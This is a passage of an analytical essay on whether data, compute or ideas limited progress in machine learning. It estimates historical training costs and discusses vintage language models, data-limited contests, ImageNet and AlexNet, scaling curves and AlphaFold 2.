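1. The network has 3.8 million weights. At six operations per weight, as in the treebank estimates, training on one frame of speech takes 6 × 3.8 million ≈ 23 million operations.
2. The training sentences contain about 1.1 million frames, so one pass through them takes 2.5 × 10¹³ operations.
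3. Training took 124 passes, or 3.1 × 10¹⁵ operations.
4. A good workstation in 1990 did perhaps 10 million operations a second. It would have needed 3.1 × 10⁸ seconds, which is 3,600 days, or about ten years.
5. The Top500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, began in June 1993. The machine at the top, a Connection Machine CM-5 at Los Alamos, did 59.7 billion operations a second. It would have needed 52,000 seconds, or about 14 hours.

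The same method gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations for GPT-1, from its 117 million weights and 100 passes through the 985 million words that BookCorpus supposedly contained. OpenAI estimated 0.96 petaflop-days, which is 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The largest version of BERT had about 340 million weights, and Google trained it for a million steps on batches of 256 passages of up to 512 tokens each, which comes to at most 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

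The workstation speeds in the table are round assumptions: 10 million operations a second in 1990, a billion in 2001, 10 billion in 2006, and 6 trillion in 2015, when a desktop computer could have a fast graphics card. The supercomputer speeds are from the Top500 lists. Project Gutenberg had about 20,000 books in 2006. At the average length of its books, that is roughly a billion words, as many as in BookCorpus.

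| Network | Dataset and year | Days on a workstation | Days on the fastest supercomputer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech network (2013) | TIMIT, 1990 | 3,600 | 0.6 (machine of 1993) |
| BERT (2018) | Wikipedia's first year, 2001 | 3.1 million | 430 |
| BERT (2018) | Wikipedia's bulk files, 2006 | 310,000 | 11 |
| GPT-1 (2018) | Project Gutenberg, 2006 | 80,000 | 3 |
| GPT-1 (2018) | BookCorpus, 2015 | 130 | 0.02 |

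The 2001 row is there only for completeness, since Wikipedia had very little text in its first year. The two rows for 2006 show that an ordinary computer would have needed more than two centuries to train GPT-1, while the fastest supercomputer, Blue Gene/L in California, did 280 trillion operations a second and could in theory have finished in three days.

### What the table leaves out

I doubt that Blue Gene/L could have trained GPT-1 in three days. Training requires storing at least four numbers for every weight: the weight, its slope, and two running averages that set the size of the next adjustment. At four bytes each, these take up 1.9 gigabytes. Each of Blue Gene/L's 65,536 nodes had about half a gigabyte of memory, so the programmers would have had to split the network as well as the text across nodes.

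Top500 speeds also overstate how fast the machines run most programs, because the lists rank them by how fast they solve one huge set of linear equations. Most other programs run much more slowly. OpenAI assumed that its graphics cards worked at a third of their top speed on GPT-1, which took a month to train on eight of them. The speech network would have been poorly suited to the CM-5. Each of the 1,024 processors would do about 22,000 operations on a frame, and then they would have to exchange results before any of them could start on the next frame.

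Software also makes the work easier now. Researchers specify a network's layers, and a library derives the backward pass and runs it on a GPU. In 1993, someone would have written all of that code by hand for a particular supercomputer.

The calculation leaves out the failed runs needed to find the recipe, and these probably matter most. When Melis and colleagues tuned one of their LSTMs for the Penn Treebank, the search took about 1,500 trials. At 14 hours each, that many trials of the speech network would have occupied the fastest computer in the world for about two and a half years, and whoever asked for that time would have had to explain why they expected a neural network to be worth it.

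So the table is better evidence of what was impossible than of what was possible. It shows that a researcher in 2006 could not have trained GPT-1 on one workstation, even with the right ideas. It is less conclusive about the speech network, because ten years of training on one workstation would take a few months on forty, if someone could have divided the work.

### Language models trained only on old text

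The opposite experiment uses modern methods and computers on text that stops at an early date. Several groups have recently trained such "vintage" language models, partly for historians. A University of Zurich team that includes Göttlich, Loibner and Voth trained one of them, Ranke-4B. In *History LLMs*, the three explain that a model trained on modern text is a poor guide to what people expected at the time, because its knowledge of how events turned out can't be removed.

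*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest of these models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small Polish models on 3.1 billion words, mostly from periodicals, for about $104. The independent model *GPT-1905* is closely related to GPT-1900, which has an earlier cut-off.

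| Model | Language | Text up to | Weights (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest version | Polish | 1918 | 0.35 | 6.7 |
| GPT-1905 | English | 1904 | 3.3 | about 40 |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 |
| Ranke-4B | Several versions | 1913 to 1946 | 4 | 80 |
| talkie | English | 1930 | 13 | 260 |

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models, though not Ranke-4B, on standard multiple-choice questions. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. For comparison, they included GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model from 2025. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gets about 25 per cent.

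| Model | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in 1800s style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

Talkie did a little better than GPT-2 XL but has more than eight times as many weights. Qwen3-4B did much better than talkie with less than a third as many weights. That looks like strong evidence for the value of modern text.

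For the test in the last column, Luo and colleagues picked 5,362 HellaSwag questions about fairly timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern language model rewrite them as if before 1800, which gave 2,048 usable questions. The modern models scored 7 to 12 points lower than on the original questions, while GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM scored about 4 points higher. Talkie came within two points of Qwen3-4B, a gap that could be chance with so few questions. So the ordinary tests partly measure familiarity with modern prose. However, a modern model imitated the old style, and nobody knows how well the imitation matches real prose of the period.

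Levine and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and the same number of operations, so only the data differed. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on core language understanding and arithmetic, and talkie was weaker on knowledge.

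They also tested the vintage models on programming. They gave each model a few example programs in Python, then allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models solved only problems that needed one line or a small edit to an example, such as changing a plus to a minus to undo a cipher. Larger vintage models did slightly better, but all remained far behind models trained on the web, which is full of code. Books from before 1931 contain no Python programs, and no current method seems able to make up for that.

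### The quality of the transcriptions

Bad transcription also hurts performance. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old texts, transcribed either by people or by conventional scanning software. For the same amount of compute, models trained on the scanned versions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of those trained on the human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 per cent. Newer AI-based scanning software makes fewer errors, but they found that it tends to insert modern facts into the text, which defeats the purpose of using old texts.

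TypewriterLM is a point in favour of data gating, because the data needed for a large model of old English became available only after the methods did. About 98 per cent of its text comes from Harvard's scanned books. The books were written before 1914, but Harvard released their text only in 2025, and a 54-billion-token collection of English books would have been very hard to assemble without it.

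But computing power had been limited before then. Talkie's training took at least 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-1's. Blue Gene/L would have needed more than two years to perform them. So in 2006, a perfect transcription of every book printed before 1931 would mostly have gone unused, as Wikipedia did.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They are raising support for the project, and the forecast is untested. If it comes true, it will show that text nearly all in print by 1930 was enough to train a chatbot like those of 2022, and that the delay was due to other things, including transcription.

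### Checking for later text

All of this depends on the text predating the model's cut-off. A journal with the wrong date in the catalogue, or a Victorian novel with a modern introduction, can expose a model to information about later events, a problem researchers call leakage.

In the Hacker News discussion *History LLMs* (iamwil, 2025), Göttlich described how the Zurich team tried to keep out text from after the cut-off. The team dropped documents with doubtful dates, used the latest date when a document had several, and tested during training whether the model was learning facts from before the cut-off but not from after it.

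Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for telltale short phrases and used it to remove whole documents, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of talkie produced Franklin Roosevelt's name and a list of his New Deal laws when asked who was president of the United States in 1936. The 13-billion-parameter version can still produce some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

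Kocur searched the Polish text for modern words before training, which took a lot of judgement. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in a 1914 newspaper. A scanned encyclopedia contained the year 1989 because the software had misread 1289, and a 1908 document mentioned 1968 as the year a loan would be paid off. A check of the catalogue after the clean-up found that modern translations and similar works from the library of literary texts still made up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus.

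Luo and colleagues tested finished models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated 1700 to 2025. They measured how surprising each event's description was to a model in bits per byte, a unit much like the bits per character of the compression contest. For the vintage models, surprise rose around the cut-off date and stayed higher for later events. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed flat.

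Next they asked the models about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict scoring rule, which required the right year and some real knowledge of the event, one version of TypewriterLM correctly answered 0.1 per cent of the questions about events after 1913, or about one in 1,168. The low figure isn't very reassuring, because the model also answered only 6.2 per cent of the questions about events before the cut-off, and a model that can't recall most of what it was supposed to learn won't recall most of what leaked either. Talkie, after further training as a chatbot, is a better test. Under the strict rule it correctly answered 34.5 per cent of the questions about events before its cut-off and none about later events. Under the looser rule, which ignored the year, 0.9 per cent of its answers about later events counted as correct.

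Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to journals that had started before 1913. The catalogue dated every issue of a journal by the year of its first issue.

Leaks this small probably don't explain much of the scores on science or everyday scenes, but they would matter a great deal for any claim that a vintage model predicted later developments.

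### Contests with a fixed amount of text

Vintage models apply modern methods to old text. Some contests instead fix the amount of text, so that only methods or compute can differ.

Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced the BabyLM Challenge in their *Call for Papers*. Two of its three tracks limited entrants to 10 million or 100 million words from a prepared collection modelled on the language children hear. Entrants could change the design of the network, the training task or the order of the text. The third track limited only the amount of text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, replaced it with a track for papers and let entrants build their own collections within the word limits.

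The limit exists because children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models train on thousands of times as many. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners of the first contest scored higher on its tests than models trained on trillions of words. The winners used LTG-BERT, a version of BERT that combines several later refinements of the transformer. Training on shorter passages also helped, as did having a small network imitate a larger one. The most popular idea, giving the network easy text before hard text as one might teach a child, mostly failed.

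I wouldn't take the comparison with trillions of words too literally, because the tests concentrate on grammar and on tasks for which the networks get some extra training. A set of 100 million words also can't include much of the chemistry or case law in a large model's training data. Still, the winning changes were all ideas that people could try without a new dataset.

In the second contest, the best entry trained one network on both BERT's task and GPT's. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also reports a strong positive relationship between the number of operations used in training and an entry's average score, even though the text was fixed.

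Some of that help comes from model size. Kocur's three Polish models all trained on the same text, and adding weights improved them about twice as much as a second pass through it.

The "slowrun" takes this to an extreme. The name plays on speedruns, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set score as quickly as possible on eight graphics cards. In the slowrun, everyone gets the same 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing time, and the lowest error on new text wins. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), the organisers needed only a few weeks to get results from 100 million tokens that would normally take a standard model a billion.

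They got this result with methods that would be familiar to anyone who had worked on the Penn Treebank. They compared several rules for adjusting the weights and chose the one that did best when the network went through the same text many times. They made the network bigger until it began to overfit, then regularised it heavily. They also trained ten separate models of 1.8 billion weights each and averaged their predictions. In a discussion of *NanoGPT Slowrun*, one of the people behind it said that the heavy regularisation and the averaging came partly from a 2025 Stanford paper on the same problem.

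By a rough estimate, training the averaged models on a tenth of the text takes 36 times as much computation as training the standard model on all of it, before counting the extra passes. This assumes that the standard model follows the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, so with a billion tokens it has 50 million weights. Counting one step for each weight and token, one pass through its text takes 50 million × 1 billion = 5 × 10¹⁶ steps. One pass through the smaller text by all the averaged models takes 18 billion weights × 100 million tokens = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ steps.

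So compute and ideas can replace data, but this takes so much computing that most people would do it only if they had no more text. The web still had plenty in 2026, so the slowrun is mainly a bet that text will become scarce. Its organisers argue that computing power grows much faster than the supply of text, and that data will eventually become the bottleneck. They have a stake in that view, the tenfold figure is their own, and the new text they test on comes from the same source as the training text. But their result points in the same direction as the treebank's history, in which regularisation, averaging and tuning halved perplexity on unchanged text.

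### The hardware lottery

Different ideas succeed in a speedrun and a slowrun. Averaging ten enormous models would take far too long in a speedrun, and a trick that makes a network run faster helps little in a slowrun. In research generally, which ideas succeed likewise depends on the chips people can buy.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation was around for decades while computers had general-purpose processors that were badly suited to it. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. She worried that the next good idea could fail because companies now build chips specifically for today's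 networks. One of her examples is capsule networks, which run poorly on existing chips. In this design, by Hinton and others, small groups of neurons represent the parts of an object and their positions.

Work on the old datasets fits this pattern. Gaussian mixtures suited laboratories with many ordinary computers, and transformers suited graphics cards. Merity and colleagues kept the standard LSTM partly so they could use NVIDIA's fast software. A researcher with an equally good idea that changed the LSTM's equations could not have used that software, would have trained models much more slowly, and might have given up.

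One good objection to the argument is that chips increasingly follow the ideas, so "lottery" overstates the role of luck. Google designed its own neural-network chips because neural networks already worked. Running efficiently on the machines people have is also a real virtue in a method. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already drawn nearly the opposite lesson in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power beat cleverer, specialised ones in the long run, which would make it fairly predictable which methods win.

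It is also hard to test, because the ideas that lost the lottery mostly left no results to compare. In GPT-1's comparison with an LSTM, pretraining mattered more than switching to the design that suited the chips. This is only a hint, because both networks ran on the same graphics cards, and such a comparison can't include a design that nobody could afford to train.

If Hooker is even partly right, the supercomputer column in the cost table is too optimistic, because it treats all operations as equal. It also becomes harder to say whether ideas or compute were scarce at a given time, since the transformer was an idea whose benefit was largely that it made better use of compute.

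## Cases where data did arrive last

The best evidence that some methods had to wait for data comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images, came out in 2009. Three years later, AlexNet used it to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin, with a kind of neural network that dated from the 1980s.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Her earlier dataset, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and her programs had done better when they trained on it. According to Understanding AI, she took about 22,000 names of countable things from WordNet and used Google's image search to find candidate pictures. She planned to hire students to check them, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments,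 cut that to two years, with three people looking at each of the 14 million images. Many of the photographs were already on the web, but Li had lacked a practical way to label them.

In 2010 Li started a yearly contest using 1.4 million ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won the first two contests, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. In 2012 AlexNet's top five predictions included the right label for 85 per cent of the test images, 10 points more than the 2011 winner's. AlexNet was a convolutional network, much like LeCun's networks of the 1990s but larger. Morris puts AlexNet first on his list of breakthroughs.

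But AlexNet needed computing power as well as images. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that training it required 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the workstation speeds assumed earlier, that would have taken 15 years in 2001 and a year and a half in 2006. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, trained it on two graphics cards, which were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor.

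AlexNet also had about 47 weights for every training image, so overfitting was a serious risk. To reduce it, the network was trained with dropout, which Hinton's group had only just introduced, and on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. It also used max(0, *z*) instead of σ, which made training much faster. So the last ingredient to arrive was dropout, not ImageNet, although a smaller network might have won without it.

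ImageNet was not enough on its own in the first two years of its contest. No neural network won in 2010 or 2011, although entrants had the images and graphics cards were already fast enough for Cireşan and colleagues to set their MNIST record.

### How error falls as a dataset grows

Whether AlexNet could have won with fewer images depends on how quickly errors fall as a dataset grows. The usual curve for *n* training examples is

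error ≈ *a* + *b* · *n*^(−*c*)

Here *a* is the error that remains however much data is added, for instance because some labels are wrong. The number *b* depends on the method, and *c* determines how fast the error falls as the number of examples grows.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured this curve at the Chinese company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on subsets of large datasets, each about twice as big as the one before, and looked for the best network size for each subset. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time. The curve appeared in all the tasks they tried, and none of the real tasks reached the floor *a*. The last column, calculated from their values of *c*, shows how much more data it takes to halve the error.

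| Task | *c* | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the object in an ImageNet photograph | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Transcribing speech, letter by letter | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word (logarithm of perplexity) | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Better network designs lowered *b* but left *c* about the same. The next table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Both methods have *a* = 5 per cent and *c* = 0.3, while *b* is 400 for the old method and 300 for the new one.

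| Training examples | Old method, error (per cent) | New method, error (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 55.4 | 42.8 |
| 10,000 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| 100,000 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 8.2 | 7.4 |

Suppose specialists have written a program by hand that gets 20 per cent of cases wrong. With 10,000 examples, a researcher can see that the new learning method beats the old one, but both do worse than the handwritten program. With 100,000 examples, both do better than the program. We can't tell from the date a dataset first appeared whether the researcher had 10,000 examples or 100,000, so the dataset's size matters more than its existence.

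In this example, the new method helps as much as having 2.6 times as much data. If *c* were 0.066, as it is for predicting words, the same improvement in *b* would help as much as having 80 times as much data. This helps explain why one good idea could improve language models so much on a corpus as small as the Penn Treebank.

When trained on fewer than about 25 ImageNet images per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Caltech 101 had about 90 images per category, and ImageNet's contest had well over 1,000.

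For the "first five guesses" score, Hestness and colleagues found *c* = 0.488. On that curve, AlexNet's error of 15 per cent would have risen to 25 per cent, the 2011 winner's error, with about 450,000 images instead of 1.28 million. With a tenth of the images, it would have risen to 46 per cent. These figures are rough because the curve comes from later networks trained without some of the usual protection against overfitting. A support vector machine would also have done worse on fewer images, so AlexNet might still have come first. But the result would have persuaded far fewer people, and in that sense the size of ImageNet was essential.

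### Studies of very large collections

Some researchers had argued for more data well before ImageNet. Hestness and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill on choosing between words that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Any well-edited text supplies the right answers. Banko and Brill trained several kinds of program on up to a billion words, roughly a thousand times as many as in the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* portion. The programs' errors appear to follow the same sort of curve.

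In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made the general case in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". Mihai summarises it in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, saying that physics has elegant equations, but messy subjects such as language and economics may not, and in those subjects the amount of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Mihai was reporting a lecture by Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher, who gave an example from his own work. His group had guessed where photographs were taken by finding the most similar pictures in a large collection. Google researchers later got better results with a neural network, but they also used more pictures. Efros, reviewing their paper, asked them to try the simple method on the larger collection, and it did about as well as the neural network.

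In both cases the data already existed. Banko and Brill used ordinary text, and Efros used photographs from Flickr. These studies show that people were using too little of the available data, not that they were waiting for a dataset.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues noted in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) that graphics cards had become more powerful and networks larger since 2012, while the largest training set in common use had stayed at about a million of ImageNet's 14 million images. They trained a network on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of them wrong, and then fine-tuned it for other tasks. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent, and object detection scores rose with the logarithm of the number of training images.

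However, their experiment changed compute along with the data. Networks trained on smaller subsets made the same number of passes over their data, so they got proportionally less training. The figures below are for the object-finding task, where higher is better.

| Images used for pretraining | Training steps (millions) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 million, ImageNet | 5 | 34.5 |
| 30 million, part of JFT-300M | about 3.6 | 31.9 |
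| 300 million, JFT-300M | 12 | 35.0 |
| 300 million, JFT-300M | 36 | 36.8 |

ImageNet's 1.2 million carefully checked images gave a better result than 30 million noisy ones, with only slightly more training. A full training run on JFT-300M would have taken 90 million steps. Sun and colleagues ran out of time and stopped at 36 million, after two months on 50 graphics cards, so they were short of compute even at Google. Larger networks also gained more from the extra images (3 points with 152 layers, 1.9 with 50).

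*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), a later Google paper, separates the two inputs better by comparing the same network trained on JFT-300M and on a version with nearly 3 billion images. The larger set gave a better network even before training had got through 300 million images, when neither run had repeated many images. So more variety helps at a fixed amount of compute, and not only by preventing memorisation.

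### Dividing the credit for ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to work out how much of the progress on ImageNet came from each input. They collected 124 image recognition models, with the year, the number of training images and the estimated compute for each, and fitted the formula

accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)

where σ is the squashing function from Nielsen's digit network. *C* rises with the logarithm of compute and with the year, and *D* rises with the logarithm of the number of images and with the year. The year stands in for better algorithms. Neither factor can exceed 1, so a shortage of data limits accuracy however much compute there is.

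With their estimates, the formula puts AlexNet's first-guess accuracy at 61 per cent. Ten times as much compute would add about 6 points, and ten times as many images would add about 1 point.

As with reruns, the credit each input gets depends on the order of the changes, so Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average over all possible orders. Karpathy's digit experiment is a simple example. More data removed 28 mistakes when he added it before the later methods (82 to 54) and 8 when he added it after them (32 to 24), so its Shapley value is 18. The later methods removed 50 mistakes when added first and 30 when added after the data, so their Shapley value is 40. By this measure, the later methods get 69 per cent of the credit and the data gets 31 per cent.

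| Progress on ImageNet between | Algorithms (per cent) | Compute (per cent) | Data (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet and ResNet-50 | 65 | 35 | None |
| AlexNet and BiT-L | 41 | 47 | 12 |
| ResNet-50 and BiT-L | 31 | 47 | 22 |
| ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e | 30 | 42 | 28 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network from 2015. The later networks in the table trained on larger datasets than ImageNet's contest set. In its summary of the paper, the research organisation Epoch AI gives round shares of 45 per cent for compute, 45 per cent for algorithms and 10 per cent for data.

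These shares are little help in judging whether data was the limiting factor in 2012, because the comparison begins with AlexNet. Every model compared had at least ImageNet to learn from, so the shares leave out the effect of ImageNet's arrival. The formula also counts images without regard to their quality, so gains from cleaner labels would be counted as gains from better algorithms. The evidence on data was also thin. Without extra assumptions to steady the estimates, about 5 per cent of the simulated datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

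The results also look very different from those of Hestness and colleagues, whose findings imply that nine times as many images would halve the error. Two things probably explain most of the gap. Hestness and colleagues let the networks and the training grow with the data, while Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is for fixed compute. They also used parts of ImageNet itself, while the extra images used to train the later models came from other collections and were less like the test images.

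### Better algorithms or better text?

For language models, an efficiency gain of 10 means that a tenth of the compute now gives the same result. By one widely used estimate from Epoch AI researchers, algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* warns that compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

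Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace gains in training efficiency to particular ideas. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes on the same text. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy score and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the estimated total gain of 3,360 times.

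That total excludes gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on these gains, but they estimated from other people's work, with a lot of uncertainty, that better data contributed a factor of 3 or less.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues the opposite by comparing two model families, Meta's Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. It says their designs are practically identical, but Qwen3 does far better because its training data is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. The essay describes its own evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposes settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

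In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the combinations, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations, about an eighth of what GPT-1 took. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times.

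They describe the two gains as mostly independent, but judging by their own numbers, the gains seem to overlap a good deal. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, whereas the newest recipe on the newest text improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found similar overlap among design changes, where a predicted 21.7-fold gain turned out to be 7.9-fold.

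Patel and Han acknowledge the other weaknesses. Small models may gain more than large ones from carefully chosen text, because they can't absorb as much of it. Many design improvements were also meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect. Quite different text might do better on another set of tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 collection, probably because the tests contained little of either.

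Epoch AI now accepts, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. This would support only a weak form of data gating, because most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages. The filtering improved, for example by training a program to predict which pages will make a model better. Like deforming MNIST's digits, filtering is an idea for using data that already exists.

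Companies also pay for new data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* puts the revenue of two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around a billion dollars each, apparently mostly from AI laboratories. These companies have doctors and other experts write questions and worked answers aimed at particular skills. This work is much closer to building ImageNet, and Patel and Han's experiment does not include it.

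### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of shapes that laboratories have measured, opened in 1971. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2 beat all other methods by a significant margin in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years.

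The lag is 49 years if counted from the archive's founding in 1971, but it held only a handful of structures then. Its useful size is also smaller than its total because many entries are near-copies of one another. According to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, DeepMind trained the first AlphaFold on 29,427 structures after filtering out similar ones. That version won the previous contest, with accurate predictions for 24 of the 43 targets that had no known relative to use as a template. The archive can't have grown enormously in the two years between the contests, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than new structures.

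Part of it came from a new design built around attention. AlphaFold 2 also relies on a second kind of data:

1. For each protein, the program searches large databases for related chains from other species and lines them up.
2. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded shape.
3. The network combines these hints with what it has learned from measured shapes, and outputs a position for every atom.

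AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, which works only if enough related sequences are known. Databases such as UniRef90 and MGnify supply these sequences, without structures, and they grew mostly after 2000, when DNA sequencing became cheap. A researcher with AlphaFold 2's design in 1990 would have had few known structures to train on and few related sequences to compare.

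The same databases provided extra training examples. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that the network reached high accuracy when trained on the archive alone. DeepMind then used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 chains, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures. Predictions made up three quarters of the final mixture, according to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*. Adding them improved accuracy considerably, much as machine-parsed sentences had helped Vinyals's parser.

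So data was partly the constraint, because there were too few measured shapes to get the best out of the design. An outside group has since repeated the result with open data. On 90 targets from the next contest, *OpenProteinSet* (2023) reports an average score of 73.8 out of 100 for the group's copy and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, a difference well within the margin of error. The copy could reach up to 90 per cent of its final accuracy in less than 3 per cent of the training time, so it takes fairly little computing to find out whether a change to the design is promising.

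### Large enough to test an idea

*AgentFold* (2026) describes an automated search for better protein-folding networks that trains its candidates on only 1,000 chains, chosen so that large families of similar proteins don't dominate. The set can be this small because the search only has to tell better designs from worse ones, not produce a network for real use.

A dataset can be large enough to test an idea but too small for that idea to outperform other methods widely. The researcher with 10,000 examples in the invented table was in this position. MNIST was large enough in 1998 to show that convolutional networks read digits better than plain networks, but not that they would beat other methods on ordinary photographs. TIMIT's three hours of speech were enough to show that stacking LSTM layers works, but it took hundreds of hours of telephone calls to show that deep networks could replace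 the established recognisers.

Hestness and colleagues think researchers can deliberately compare designs on a small subset of the data first. If a better design lowers error by the same proportion at every dataset size, the design that does best on the subset should also do best on the full dataset, provided the subset is large enough for the networks to do better than guessing.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and they warn that an important idea may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. Erdil and Besiroglu mention, for example, that Karpathy tried a miniature transformer on his digit dataset, with the same compute as the 1989 network, and it did poorly. Anyone who had tested the design on that dataset in 1989 would have had good reason to drop it.

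## What the lags suggest about faster AI research

Some of the methods that ended the lags would have run on fairly old computers. If more people had been looking for them, or had worked faster, the results might have come years earlier. How many years earlier matters to AI companies, which now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and hope the models will eventually do most of the research.

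### Years that earlier ideas could have saved

More thinking shortens a delay caused by a missing idea. When chips are too slow, it helps only if it goes into designing better chips. When experiments are expensive, it helps only if researchers can make the experiments smaller or choose them better.

A rough upper limit assumes that researchers knew the full recipe for each result as soon as the data came out and could spare one ordinary computer for six months. At the 2001 speed assumed in the earlier cost table, the speech network would have taken about five weeks to train and the large treebank network about six months. Real programs ran much more slowly. Cireşan's timings imply only about 400 million operations a second on an ordinary processor in 2010, so a cautious estimate is that both networks became feasible in 2007, when graphics cards became easier to program.

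| Result | Lag (years) | Earliest training date | Most that ideas could have saved (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST: big plain network, 2010 | 12 | 2007 | 3 |
| TIMIT: three-layer recurrent network, 2013 | 22 | 2001 to 2007 | 6 to 12 |
| Penn Treebank: large LSTM with dropout, 2014 | 21 | 2001 to 2007 | 7 to 13 |
| Open text in bulk (from 2006): GPT-1, 2018 | 12 | 2015 | 3 |

Ideas alone could have removed about a quarter of the lag for MNIST and for open text, and between a quarter and three fifths of it for TIMIT and the treebank. These figures are too high, because they leave out the trials needed to find the recipe. On a workstation from 2001, each trial in Melis's search for good treebank settings would have taken six months, so finishing the search in that time would have required 1,500 workstations. More researchers with a larger budget might have managed that, but not if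 they had to share the same few machines.

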